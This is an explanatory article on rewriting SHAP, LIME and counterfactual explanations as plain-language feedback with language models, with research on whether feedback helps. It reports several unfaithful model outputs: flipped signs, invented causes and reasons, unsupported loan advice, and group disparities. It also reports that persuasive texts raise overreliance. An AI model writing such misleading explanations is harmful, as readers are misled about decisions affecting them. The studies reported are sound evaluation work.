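# Turning machine-learning explanations into plain-language feedback, and whether the feedback changes what people do or learn

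## What it means to turn a model's explanation into feedback

Machine-learning models estimate which students are likely to fail a course, how closely a trainee surgeon's movements resemble an expert's, and whether a loan applicant will repay. The field of explainable AI develops ways to work out which inputs drove such an estimate. The results are usually numbers and charts, which are more useful to the engineers who build models than to the student, the surgeon or the applicant. Researchers have therefore started to rewrite them as a few plain sentences, often using a large language model. They hope people can use the text as feedback, meaning information about their own performance or situation that they can act on. Some systems skip the explanation and base the text on statistics about recent behaviour, such as how many hard stops a driver made in a week.

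### Models, attributions and counterfactuals

A predictive model is a rule that uses known facts about a case, called inputs or features, to estimate something unknown. Suppose a college has a model that estimates the probability that a student will fail from two inputs, the number of missed assignments and the number of visits to the course website. A training procedure, not a person, produced the rule by fitting it to the records of earlier students, whose results the college already knew.

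Some rules are simple enough to read directly. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of the field, give the linear model as an example:

y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ

Here y is the output, a₀ is a baseline, each x is an input and each k is the weight on that input. The sign of a weight shows whether more of the input raises or lowers the output, and its size shows how strongly. Deep neural networks are often more accurate on hard problems, but nobody can read their rule off in this way. A *feature attribution* is a number for each input that measures how far it pushed a model's output up or down. Many attribution methods restore the additive form for one prediction at a time:

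output = baseline + contribution of input 1 + … + contribution of input n

The *SHAP value* is a widely used attribution of this kind. It is named after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. For a model, the baseline is usually the average output, and the "winnings" are the gap between that average and the output for the person. To divide the gap, the method fixes the person's inputs one at a time, records how much each one moves the expected output, and averages these changes over every possible order of the inputs.

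Suppose the college's average risk is 20% and the model's output for one student is 60%. With only her number of missed assignments fixed at its actual value, the expected output is 35%. With only her number of website visits fixed, it is 30%. If the assignments come first, they add 15 points and the visits then add 25. If the visits come first, they add 10 and the assignments then add 30. The SHAP value for assignments is the mean of 15 and 30, or 22.5 points, and the value for visits is the mean of 25 and 10, or 17.5. Adding both values to the average risk gives the model's output, since 20 + 22.5 + 17.5 = 60.

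Fifteen of the forty points arise only because missed work and rare visits occur together, and the method splits them evenly between the two. "Your missed assignments added 22.5 points" is therefore correct, but the student may well take it to mean that a normal assignment record would lower her risk by 22.5 points, when the expected fall in this example is 30.

An attribution also describes the model, not the world. Struggling students may stay away from the website because they have already given up, and then extra clicking will lower the model's output without helping them in the exam. Mumuni and Mumuni add that when inputs are correlated, even a linear model's weights don't adequately show what each input contributes, and that a method that explains a finished model from outside may not follow the model's true workings. *Faithfulness* can thus fail when the method produces numbers from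 the model, and again when someone writes a *narrative* (a short text) from those numbers and, for instance, turns a minus into a plus.

A *counterfactual explanation* states which changes to the inputs would have given a different output. If the college flags everyone above 50%, the student's might read: "Had you missed one assignment instead of four, the model would have put your risk at 45%, and the college would not have flagged you." A program finds this explanation by searching for the imaginary case x′ closest to the real case x whose output f(x′) falls on the other side of the threshold. Designers have to define "close", and different definitions yield different advice for the same person. An unrestricted search may also return a change that nobody can make, such as being five years younger. To make the feedback *actionable*, designers have to restrict the search to inputs the recipient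 can change. Even then, the explanation holds only for the model as it was when it made the prediction, and a student who follows the advice exactly could still fail.

### Three subjects for one message

Feedback built around a model can describe the model's reasons, the person's performance or the model's track record. The sentences look alike, and a message can easily slide from one subject to another. For the same student:

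- Why the model gave its output: "The model put your risk of failing at 60%, mainly because you missed four assignments."
- How the person has been performing: "You missed four of the last ten assignments, up from one in the ten before."
- How accurate the model has been: "Of every ten students whom the model flagged last year, six failed."

A student who asks "why did I get this score?" needs the sentence about reasons, which can be faithful to the model even when the prediction is wrong. If she asks "how am I doing?", she needs the sentence about her assignments, which would be just as true if the college had no model. (A text made only of such statistics is a *performance summary*.) If she asks "should I believe this?", she needs the track record, because the other two sentences don't bear on that question. Missed assignments appear in both the reasons and the performance summary, so she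 may mistake one for the other and think she has learnt what caused her difficulties, when she has learnt only what caused her score.

### What a study can measure

Researchers can test such texts in several ways, some of which prove much more than others. The table lists the outcomes from weakest to strongest.

| Outcome | What researchers record | Why the next outcome may not follow |
|---|---|---|
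| Liking the text | Ratings of how clear, useful or trustworthy it seems | People can enjoy a text and misread it |
| Understanding it | Answers to questions about its meaning | People can grasp a text and reject it, or have no means to act on it |
| Following the advice | Whether people take the suggested step while the advice is in front of them | One step is not a habit |
| Changed behaviour | What people do afterwards in their ordinary work or study | The change may last only as long as the messages keep coming |
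| Learning | Performance after the feedback or AI help has gone | The skill may be confined to the task that people practised |
| Transfer | Performance on a new or harder task, again without help | |

Whether people follow a model's advice is a problematic outcome to measure, because the advice may be wrong. A high rate of agreement with wrong advice is *overreliance*, and a study that counts agreement without checking the model's answers will count overreliance as success.

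Workplace psychologists have long split the response to feedback into similar stages. *Examining the relationship between supervisory feedback characteristics and employee feedback processing* (Zyberaj, 2026) uses a 1979 model in which employees perceive feedback, accept it, want to respond and form an intention to do so. The process can fail at any stage: people may think the feedback is inaccurate, accept it without wanting to act, or intend to act but never do. Zyberaj pooled 24 studies and found an average correlation of 0.36 between features of a supervisor's feedback, such as credibility, and these reactions. That is a fairly strong association, but it covers reactions only up to intentions, not behaviour.

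Understanding feedback clearly can even lead people to respond in the wrong way. *The future of feedback*, a study of workplace reviews, brings together research finding that people often dispute bad news about their performance, lower their goals or remember the news as more positive than it was.

How much people like feedback has long misled people about whether it works. *Feedback Interventions*, a short 1998 article by the psychologists Kluger and DeNisi, traces much of the modern faith in feedback to a 1956 review by Ammons. He argued that feedback motivates people to do better, partly on the evidence that they like to receive it. Kluger and DeNisi point out that he confused wanting to hear feedback with wanting to improve.

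People don't have to pass through the outcomes in order. A driver may intensely dislike a report and still brake more gently the next week. Ratings therefore don't show whether a text worked, and a researcher who wants to claim that people learned from it has to measure their learning directly.

### Feedback can make performance worse

Accurate feedback does not always help, though for much of the 20th century psychologists assumed that it did, at least a little. They based this on Edward Thorndike's "law of effect", which implied that praise and criticism should both improve performance, because praise reinforces the right behaviour and criticism punishes the wrong one. Some early results contradicted this assumption. Sidney Pressey built a mechanical device that immediately showed students whether their answers to a multiple-choice test were correct. He reported that it improved learning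 in most cases but reduced it in some, including the learning of Russian vocabulary. Ammons repeated Pressey's positive findings but omitted the Russian vocabulary result.

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies. It covers 607 comparisons between people who received information about their performance and people who did not, with 23,663 observations in all. On average, feedback improved performance, with an effect size d of 0.41. (The effect size is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary.) If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.41 means the average person with feedback scores higher than about 66% of those without it. But feedback lowered performance in more than a third of the comparisons.

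Some of the negative results are surely noise from small studies, but there are far too many for noise to explain them all. The comparisons average 39 observations each, and if the true effect were 0.41 everywhere, a rough calculation suggests that chance alone would make about one comparison in ten negative. Kluger and DeNisi also concluded that sampling error could not account for the pattern. Whether the feedback reported success or failure does not explain it either, since both kinds had about the same effect on average.

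Kluger and DeNisi's own explanation is based on attention. People compare feedback with a goal or standard and try to close the gap, but they can attend to only a few gaps at a time, and feedback changes which ones they attend to. It may direct their attention to the task, to its details, or to themselves. People who start to wonder whether they are any good at the task have less mental capacity left for it, and their feelings may interfere with their work. Kluger and DeNisi therefore predicted that feedback would be less effective when it contains cues to the self. Feedback that contained either praise or destructive criticism had weaker effects than feedback without such cues, which fits the prediction.

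Attention to the self may do no harm on simple or familiar tasks, and may even spur people on, but on complex tasks it uses up mental capacity they need. Kluger and DeNisi conclude that typical feedback is least helpful to the people who probably need it most. Struggling students and novice surgeons are examples.

The finding that feedback often backfires is much firmer than the attention account of why it does. Kluger and DeNisi called their theory preliminary, and its support comes largely from comparing studies with one another. Studies that used praise may have differed from the rest in other ways, and Kluger and DeNisi inferred the shift of attention from the wording of the feedback. They also admitted that they had no theory of why feedback works differently for tennis players and for managers of employees. Their account covers motivation, not learning, although they note reports that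 feedback can harm learning too, in motor skills and in tasks that call for judgement. They advised tying feedback to goals that people have already set, and testing whether it works before relying on it.

Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, took the education studies from Kluger and DeNisi's original data and added many others, for a total of 994 effects from 435 studies. They found an average effect of 0.48 after removing 35 extreme values. Only 17% of the effects were negative, about half the share Kluger and DeNisi found. The results are better partly because the set of studies is different, since all of them come from education and some lack a control group. The average was also higher in journal articles (0.49) than in dissertations (0.36), which suggests selective publication.

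Feedback that carried more information had larger effects on average. Rewards and punishments, which carry almost no information, had an average effect of 0.24. Corrections, which tell students whether they were right and what the answer was, averaged 0.46. Feedback that also helped students monitor their own attention, emotions or motivation averaged 0.99, though that figure comes from only 42 effects. This is encouraging if the aim is to replace a bare score with a paragraph, but the effects varied widely within each group.

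Delivering feedback by computer does not seem to change its effects much. *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors* (Brummer, de Boer and colleagues, 2024) found an average effect of 0.41 for 116 interventions that delivered feedback digitally, and the effects again varied between interventions. *A 25-Year Review of Research on Feedback in Organizations* (2024) describes research on workplace feedback as "not yet a story of coherent and cumulative progress".

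### Why the control group has to be random

Organisations tend to send feedback to people who have just done badly, and this creates a trap for anyone who wants to know whether it worked. A person's figures for any one week reflect partly stable habits and partly luck. Those with the worst figures tend to have poor habits and to have had a bad week. The habits persist and the bad luck mostly does not, so on average their figures improve the following week whatever anyone does. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. When the average and the spread stay the same from week to week, a simple formula describes it:

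expected next score = average + r × (this score − average)

where r is the correlation between one week's scores and the next.

Suppose a fleet's drivers average 10 hard stops a week, r is 0.5, and the manager writes to every driver who made 20. Those drivers can be expected to average 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 the following week, a fall of a quarter, even if none of them reads the letter. Drivers who made 2 can be expected to rise to about 6. If the manager scolds the worst drivers and praises the best, scolding will therefore seem to work and praise will seem to backfire, even if neither has any effect.

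To measure the letter's effect, the manager has to take the drivers who made 20 hard stops and randomly choose half to receive it. Without the letter, both halves would be expected to fall by the same amount. If the drivers without a letter fall to 15 hard stops and those with one fall to 13, the letter reduced hard stops by about 2 per driver. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed the full drop of 7 to the letter. Comparing these drivers with the rest of the fleet would not correct the error, because drivers near the average are not expected to have a similar fall.

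In education, Wisniewski and colleagues found a larger average effect in studies that only compared students before and after feedback (0.63) than in studies with a control group (0.42). Regression to the mean may explain some of the difference, as may practice and ordinary lessons between the two tests. Gains can be modest in strict designs. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, a 2026 review of 292 randomised trials among health professionals, found a median improvement of 2.7 percentage points.

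## Writing a paragraph from a table of SHAP values

Most programs that write model-based messages follow the same steps. They compute an attribution for every input, pick the inputs worth mentioning, add descriptions and context, generate the text, and compare it with the numbers it came from. Errors can enter at every step, and the final comparison catches only some of them.

### From the model to the prompt

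With two inputs, averaging over every order takes a few lines of arithmetic. With n inputs, the SHAP value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the expected output when the program fixes only those inputs at the person's own values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For a model with 20 inputs, the sum has 524,288 terms for each input, so programs need shortcuts. If the model consists of decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions about the inputs), an algorithm called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute the exact values quickly. LIME, a slightly older attribution method, makes up cases close to the person's, records the model's output for each, fits a simple linear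 model to the results, and uses the linear model's weights as the attribution.

A model of credit risk or exam results may well have 20 to 40 inputs, and SHAP assigns a value to each. The usual way to shorten the list is to rank the inputs by absolute SHAP value and keep the top few. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) describes XAIstories, an early system built on GPT-4 that works this way. Its prompt limits GPT-4 to the most important inputs and to eight sentences. Later systems keep three or four inputs.

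The remaining rows are often cryptic. A column may be named "MedInc", and a person's sex may be coded as 1. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) describes a software package that lets developers give each input a plain name and a description, say what the model is for, and choose the language and the reader's level of expertise. The package also adds a "guard prompt", because ChatGPT had more than once confused two symbols on a SHAP chart, E[f(X)] (the average output) and f(x) (the output for the person in question). The prompt defines both symbols and tells ChatGPT to treat the output as a prediction, not a diagnosis.

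Words like "large" need a point of comparison too. In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o each input's name, value and SHAP value, plus a line on what the model predicts. For one set of texts, about PDF files that might contain malware, the samples used phrases such as "the larger file size", but the prompt didn't include any information about the size of other files. An automatic grader marked every text in that set as inaccurate, and Zytek and colleagues suspect that the missing comparison was the reason. Several later systems therefore put the average value of each input in the prompt.

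### Templates and language models

The oldest way to generate the text is to fill in prepared sentences. Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018) did this in *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning* (NLG is natural-language generation), for a neural network that had refused someone credit. Their program sorted nine inputs from most to least influential according to LIME and slotted each into a sentence, with results like "Other important variables were 'assets' with the value 'none'". The wording is awkward, but code copied every sign and value from the table, so only a bug could cause a mistake. The bug would produce the same mistake for everyone, which makes it fairly easy to find.

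In *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei used a method between filling in a template and writing freely. They trained two small language models on texts by eight computer scientists, who had described charts of attributions in their own words. Only 469 of the 700 texts passed a manual check, so even people who understand these charts misreport them or leave things out. Before training, a program replaced the names of inputs and categories with placeholders, so that "volatile acidity" became F4, for example, and "high quality" became C2. Another program restored the real names at the end. The researchers did this to help the models apply what they learned in one subject to others. Using placeholders also prevents any association a model has between acidity and bad wine from distorting the text, but for the same reason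 the model can't add anything helpful about acidity.

Large language models need no special training and write much better prose. Explingo lets a developer add a few sample texts to show the style they want. Zytek and colleagues generated 2,197 texts and scored them from 0 to 4. They used a word count to score conciseness and a separate GPT-4o prompt for the other criteria, including "fluency", which they defined as resemblance to the developer's samples.

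| Samples in the prompt | Accuracy | Fluency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| Five written by people | 3.11 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| One written by a person, three by the system | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 |

Style improved, but accuracy fell. It fell less with the system's own samples, perhaps because each needed a perfect accuracy score before it could enter the prompt. If a finished text scores too low, the developer can have the program show the reader an ordinary chart instead. This safeguard depends on the grader's accuracy. The grader agreed with human labels on 48 of 50 test texts but later failed some correct texts about poisonous mushrooms.

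Language models also add things that aren't in the table. Dwiyanti and colleagues give a sample output explaining a liver disease model's prediction, which was based partly on a patient's high level of the enzyme GGT. ChatGPT's text attributes the high level to liver or bile duct problems, "possibly due to alcohol use". The disease model had no data on drinking, since its inputs were blood tests, age and sex. A patient could easily mistake the remark for something the disease model had found. A template would include such a remark only if a programmer had written it in.

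### One faithful sentence and three errors

Take an invented model of diabetes risk and an invented patient.

| | Her value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (average output) | | 0.20 |
| Body mass index | 33 | +0.15 |
| Age | 58 | +0.08 |
| Physical activity | 5 hours a week | −0.05 |
| Output for her | | 0.38 |

A faithful sentence would be: "The model put your risk of diabetes at 38%, above the average of 20%, mainly because of your body mass index of 33 and to a lesser extent your age of 58, while your five hours of activity a week lowered the figure slightly." Small changes make it wrong in different ways:

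- **Rank error:** "…mainly because of your age of 58 and to a lesser extent your body mass index of 33…" The order of importance is wrong.
- **Sign error:** "…and your five hours of activity a week raised the figure slightly further." The activity lowered it.
- **Value error:** "…mainly because of your body mass index of 38…" Her index is 33.

"Value" here means the patient's own figure, not the SHAP value. A text can also mislead by giving only the two largest contributions, in percentage points. A careful reader will add 15 and 8 to 20 and wonder why the model's output is 38% and not 43%.

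### The causal misreading

None of those labels covers the most tempting mistake, which is to subtract the SHAP value from the predicted risk (0.38 − 0.15 = 0.23) and write, "Losing weight would cut your risk to 23%." The SHAP value compares the patient's body mass index with the whole range of indexes in the population, so it doesn't give the model's output for her at any particular lower weight.

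Two models can produce the same table but give different predictions when she loses weight. Suppose both add the effect of body mass index to the effects of age and activity. Model A adds 20 percentage points for anyone with an index over 30, which is a quarter of the population. The average person therefore gets 5 points and she gets 20, so her SHAP value is 15 points. Model B adds 25 points for anyone over 28, which is 40% of the population. The average person gets 10 points and she gets 25, so her SHAP value is again 15. If her index falls to 29, model A's output drops from 38% to 18%, while model B's stays at 38%. Subtracting her SHAP value from 38% gives 23%, which neither model predicts.

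To find out what the model would predict with the lower index, someone has to run it again with that value, as a program does when it searches for a counterfactual explanation. The new prediction still doesn't show what would happen in her body.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) give a real example of such advice in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it for someone whose application for a 48-month loan had failed. Every rank, sign and value in the text is correct, but it then recommends a much shorter loan, "ideally closer to 18 months", as the most effective way to improve the applicant's chances. The prompt had asked for a next step but didn't include the loan model's output for a shorter loan. Eighteen months was the average among accepted applicants. The loan model had put this applicant's risk at 70%, and the limit for approval was 25%, so the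 shorter loan would have had to lower the risk by more than 45 percentage points to change the decision by itself. That was possible, but nothing in the prompt indicated that it would happen.

### Scoring a text against its table

Checking thousands of texts by hand is impractical, and readers can't do the job because they don't see the numbers. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, automated it with a second language model. This "extractor" receives the text and a list of the model's inputs, but not the SHAP values. For each input in the text, it records the implied rank, the sign and any value that the text states. Ordinary code then compares these entries with the table:

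accuracy = entries that match the table ÷ entries that the extractor found

The code calculates accuracy separately for rank, sign and value. In the diabetes example, the sentence with the sign error has a sign accuracy of 2/3, and the one with the rank error has a rank accuracy of 1/3 because swapping two inputs puts both in the wrong place.

To test the extractor, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the SHAP values in 60 tables before a language model wrote the texts. The extractor's entries revealed errors in all 60 texts. The method also flagged eight of 60 texts by human writers. Seven of the eight contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording, leaving one false alarm among 53 correct texts. These are good results, but shuffling a table tends to produce gross errors, and the method could still miss up to about 5% of faulty texts despite catching all 60 here.

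With detailed instructions, the 2024 models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Mistral Large got 96–99% of signs and 96–99% of values right. Their rank accuracy was lower, at 82–93%, partly because of the double counting and partly because phrases like "a minor boost" leave the order unclear. The human writers scored about 97% on signs, 93–95% on values and 94–97% on ranks.

The extractor also records the reason given in a text for each effect, such as "aggressive play is generally not appreciated in football". The table can't show whether such a reason is true. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to catch bad reasons with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a string of words is according to a language model. When they altered sensible reasons by hand to make them absurd, perplexity rose for 42 of 47. But when language models had to explain tables with reversed signs, they produced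 plausible-sounding reasons, and perplexity did not consistently rise. Perplexity would therefore probably not catch a remark like the one about alcohol.

### When the table defies common sense

The language models made more serious errors with the reversed tables. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had reversed the order of importance and flipped every sign, so that scoring goals, for instance, counted against a football team. The models were instructed to follow the table, but they restored the original sign for 15–31% of inputs, whereas they got only about 1–4% of signs wrong with genuine tables. In the student data, they most often restored the sign for past failures, which are hard to describe as helping a student.

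Errors of this kind do the most harm where people most need an explanation. If a model has learned a strange rule from faulty data, its SHAP table may expose the rule, but the language model may describe a sensible rule instead, leaving the reader wrongly reassured about how the model works.

One remedy is to send faulty texts back for correction. He and Martens (March 2026) did this in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, using several language-model agents, each with its own prompt. An evaluator extracts ranks, signs and values from the text, compares them with the table and lists the errors, and a narrator then rewrites the text. Some versions add a critic, which turns the list into precise instructions, or a coherence agent, which suggests smoother wording. They started with 100 texts from an older DeepSeek model, deliberately choosing the worst of four batches. One of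 these texts described a lack of family support as lowering a student's chance of passing, when the table showed that it raised it.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the narrator and evaluator alone reduced the number of unfaithful texts from 30 to 6 after one rewrite and 3 after a second. Adding a critic left 8 or 9, depending on the design. One text had its four inputs in the right order but introduced the last with "most critically". The critic's feedback was to reorder the sentences and change nothing else, so the phrase stayed. Adding the coherence agent as well left 25 or 28 of the original 30 texts unfaithful. The coherence agent tended to group similar factors together, which disrupted the ranking, and its suggestions sometimes included reversing a sign to match common sense.

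The loop reduces errors, including those where the text follows common sense instead of the table. But the same evaluator guides the corrections and counts the remaining errors, so a text can improve its score by making its claims easier for the evaluator to extract. The narrator, as He and Martens noticed, replaced vague adverbs with phrases like "the second most impactful factor", and the evaluator raised fewer false alarms. Readers would probably find the new wording clearer too, so this doesn't necessarily make the score misleading.

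### Who gets the wrong explanation

If language models make mistakes with particular inputs, people who share those inputs will get worse explanations. In a November 2026 study, Van den Bulck and colleagues tested whether this leads to differences between social groups. They took 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each of four public datasets, covering German borrowers, Saudi employees, Portuguese pupils and American law students. The predictive models did not use protected attributes such as sex, age, race or health. Five language models then wrote each explanation with the protected attributes in the prompt, without them, and with one of them changed. This separates the effect of a label such as "female" from the effect of the rest of a woman's record.

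More expensive models were generally more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 98.6% of signs right and GPT-4.1 got 94.4%, while the two cheapest models, Ministral 14B and GPT-4o mini, got 76.2% and 71.2%. In 86% of the sign errors across the five models, the text presented a factor in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome.

The Saudi data show how this leads to a difference between men and women. One to five years of work experience counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed the sign in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with commitment. Because more women than men had experience in that range (53% against 26%), the sign of the most important input was right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. The labels themselves mattered little. The same error affected younger employees in the data, and changing their stated age had almost no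 effect on accuracy.

For a third of the pupils, the table contained no reason for the bad outcome, because all three of the most important inputs pointed towards passing. The threshold for remedial classes was only a 10% risk of failing, so a pupil with a fairly good record could exceed it. In these cases, two of the language models made up a reason, writing remarks such as "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past" to pupils who had never failed a class.

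The language models also mentioned protected attributes without being asked to, although the prompt stated that the predictive model had not used them. GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28% of its texts for pupils in poor health and 2% of those for pupils in good health, and nearly half of these mentions described health as affecting the result. A pupil who read such a description could have believed that poor health had lowered their predicted result.

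Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model with the best overall accuracy on signs, gave 38% of non-white law applicants, but only 12% of white ones, an assurance that race and gender had played no part in the decision. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the figure fell to 10%. The assurance was true, but it took up space in texts limited to 250 words. Non-white applicants' texts mentioned 15% of the less important inputs when the prompt included race and 28% when it did not.

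Leaving protected attributes out of the prompt removed most of these mentions but not the sign errors, and it made GPT-4o mini invent more values. Only the two most expensive models, with the attributes left out, showed no significant differences between groups. With about 100 people per dataset, the study could have missed smaller differences. It also measured the texts, not people's reactions to them, and some of the decisions were hypothetical, since no employer had refused the Saudi employees a promotion because of a model. Better language models will probably make the sign errors rare, but the disclaimers are harder to dismiss as a weakness of cheap models.

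### When the table misdescribes the model

All of these scores rely on the table being correct, so a text can score 100% and still describe the model poorly. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures faithfulness to the model only if the SHAP values are themselves faithful.

Forrest and colleagues point out that methods like LIME explain an approximation of the model. If the model is strongly nonlinear near the person's case, a linear approximation will fit badly, and a text that accurately reports the approximation's weights will repeat the error.

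A less obvious weakness of SHAP values is that they depend on how the program computes v(S), the expected output when some inputs are fixed. The two common methods can disagree. Suppose a diabetes model uses only body mass index and age. Active people tend to weigh less, so the model's average output for people as active as our patient is below the general average. If the program computes v(S) from those people, physical activity gets a negative SHAP value even though the model doesn't use it. The sentence "your activity lowered the figure" would then match the table but describe the model incorrectly.

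The alternative is to give everyone the patient's activity level, leave their other inputs alone and see whether the output changes. It doesn't, so activity correctly gets a SHAP value of zero. Dwiyanti and colleagues describe TreeSHAP as working this way. But this method may feed the model combinations that hardly exist, such as extreme obesity with twenty hours of sport a week, and the model's output for them may be close to meaningless. Readers can't tell which method was used from a text that mentions only "SHAP values", and few would know to ask.

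### What readers gain

Most people prefer a paragraph to a table, but the evidence that they understand it better is mixed. Forrest and colleagues showed 39 people an explanation of the same credit refusal, 16 as a table of LIME weights and 23 as text. Those with the text rated their own understanding higher, at 4.35 out of 5 against 3.63. When tested, they did better on one question, judging that the decision had not been close, presumably because the text stated that 81% of the total influence was towards refusal. Readers of the table did better on another, picking out the inputs that had favoured the applicant (90% against 64%). The text listed all four of those inputs in its last sentence, while the table showed them without a minus sign. Neither result is strong evidence, because the sample was small, mostly male and highly educated, and participants saw only one decision.

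The surveys of XAIstories are more favourable. Over 90% of lay respondents found its SHAP-based texts convincing, and 83% of data scientists said they would probably use them to communicate with a general audience. Martens and colleagues also generated texts from counterfactuals for photographs that a model had misclassified. A program produced the counterfactuals by blurring one part of the picture after another until the model's answer changed. More than 75% of participants found these texts at least as convincing as explanations they had written themselves. But it is worrying to maximise how convincing a text is, because a language model can readily make a false reason sound plausible.

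Their fourth survey tested comprehension. Respondents played a bank employee and answered questions about loan applicants, half with a SHAP chart and half with a text. They were right significantly more often with the text, which is the best evidence so far that such texts help people understand an explanation. But one of the three questions with a known answer asked how the decision would probably change if two inputs went up or down. A SHAP table can't show that, so respondents may have scored points partly by misreading SHAP values as causal effects.

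The December 2025 evaluation of ContextualSHAP had only seven participants and measured only how well they felt they understood. Five laypeople rated the liver-disease model's SHAP charts 1.55 out of 5 on average. Generic text from ChatGPT raised this to 2.64, and text with the added names, descriptions and background raised it to 3.28, not far above the middle of the scale. The two doctors gave the same three versions 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2. They could already read the charts and mainly wanted the text to be short.

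None of these studies measured whether a text helps people notice that the model is wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) did, using texts that GPT-4o wrote without SHAP values. With these texts, people followed the model's predictions more often, whether those were right or wrong, and were no more accurate.

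## Telling students why a model predicts they will struggle

Online courses log nearly everything students do, down to each pause of a video, and in many courses most enrolled students never pass. A university can use the logs of earlier students to predict, a few weeks into a course, who is likely to fail, but a warning alone doesn't help anyone catch up. *illuMinaTE* (Swamy, Romano and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that turns the prediction into a short letter with two suggestions for the coming weeks.

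### From clicks to a letter

Swamy and colleagues used records from three courses at a European university. Only 23% of students passed the course on digital signal processing, 10% passed the one on African cities, and 45% passed the one on geomatics (the study of geographic data).

In the first stage, a program condenses each student's clicks into 45 weekly features, such as the number of online sessions, the share of videos watched, the number of problems passed and how regularly the student works at the same hour. A neural network then processes the first five weeks of features in sequence and estimates the probability that the student will fail. Its balanced accuracy, which gives passing and failing students equal weight, was 91% for signal processing, 80% for African cities and 77% for geomatics.

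An explanation method then picks out the features behind the prediction. Swamy and colleagues tried three: LIME; the contrastive explanation method (CEM), which searches for a counterfactual; and MC-LIME, which combines the two. MC-LIME takes the features that LIME ranks as important and changes them one at a time, then in pairs, then in threes, until the prediction flips.

In the third stage, a language model receives the scores, the student's own figures, the syllabus and a description of the features, and selects the causes worth mentioning. People who ask why something happened usually want one or two causes, such as the dropped cigarette that started a house fire rather than the oxygen in the air. The prompt therefore includes instructions for choosing causes. Swamy and colleagues wrote eight versions, seven based on theories of explanation from philosophy and social science and one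 that just tells the language model to think step by step.

A final prompt turns the resulting report into a 200-word letter. The prompt requires the letter to cover the student's goal, how they are doing and what to do next, with two actions for particular weeks of the course. The letter must also sound like a comforting professor and not mention the prediction.

Leaving out the prediction may spare students a discouraging number, but the message then looks like a performance summary, and students can't tell that a predictive model helped choose the facts in it. One sample letter tells a student that passing no problems in week 5 matters because solving them is "crucial for mastering the material". That may well be true, but the network had learned at most that students who solve few problems tend to fail.

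### Two theories, two causes

According to the *abnormal-conditions* theory, people explain an event by what was unusual about the situation. Its prompt is designed to elicit causes that are abnormal, recent and under the student's control. According to the *contrastive* theory, people who ask "why?" want to know why one thing happened rather than another. The prompt for this theory is designed to elicit causes that were present in the actual case and would have been absent from the alternative.

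Suppose the network predicts that a student will fail signal processing. She has solved none of the weekly problems, and in week 5 she logged in only once, down from five times a week. Both facts raised her predicted risk. If most of her classmates haven't solved the problems either, a letter written with the abnormal-conditions prompt would tend to focus on the drop in log-ins, because it is unusual and recent. A letter written with the contrastive prompt would explain why she is likely to fail rather than pass. If students who pass also miss the occasional week, but nearly all of them solve the problems, that letter would focus on the unsolved problems. Both letters would report the attribution correctly, but the first would advise her to log in more often and the second to practise.

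The real letters differed less. For one student in the signal-processing course, the abnormal-conditions letter listed two causes: passing no problems in weeks 4 and 5, and weak quiz results in week 5. The contrastive letter listed only the unsolved problems in week 5. Both recommended more practice on week 6 topics.

The contrastive letter also departed from its theory. It described the student as on track to pass, so it should have explained why the student was likely to pass rather than fail. Instead, it tried to explain the unsolved problems by contrasting them with the solved ones, and gave a lack of "problem-solving engagement" as the key difference, which hardly goes beyond restating the fact. GPT-4o, which Swamy and colleagues used as an automatic grader, might not have flagged this. It answered yes to about 98% of the quality questions on the contrastive reports, but those questions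 covered such things as whether a report had picked a target event and a contrasting one, not whether the contrast explained anything.

### Praise or a warning for the same week

The choice of language model can matter more than the theory behind the prompt. Swamy and colleagues gave three language models the same abnormal-conditions prompt about a student with a 99.74% chance of passing, according to the network. The student's number of sessions in week 5 was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o's feedback included a warning that the student's engagement that week was "notably low". Llama 3's feedback included praise for the student's "high engagement" and advice to maintain it. Gemma 2's feedback correctly noted that the student had logged in less than in other weeks.

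The prompt made this mistake easy to make. On its scale, 0 is the lowest value for any student in any week and 1 is the highest. If the busiest student logged 50 sessions in one week, 0.09 would mean four or five sessions, which could be above average, but the prompt gave no averages for comparison. CEM's importance scores also had no plus or minus signs, so the list didn't show whether the number of sessions had counted for or against the student. A warning about low engagement also fits poorly with the prediction that the student would almost certainly succeed.

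Llama 3 nevertheless scored highest of the three for its finished letters, with a yes to more than 99% of GPT-4o's questions. The questions covered whether a letter described recent events, suggested concrete actions and sounded like a teacher, but not whether its description of the student was true.

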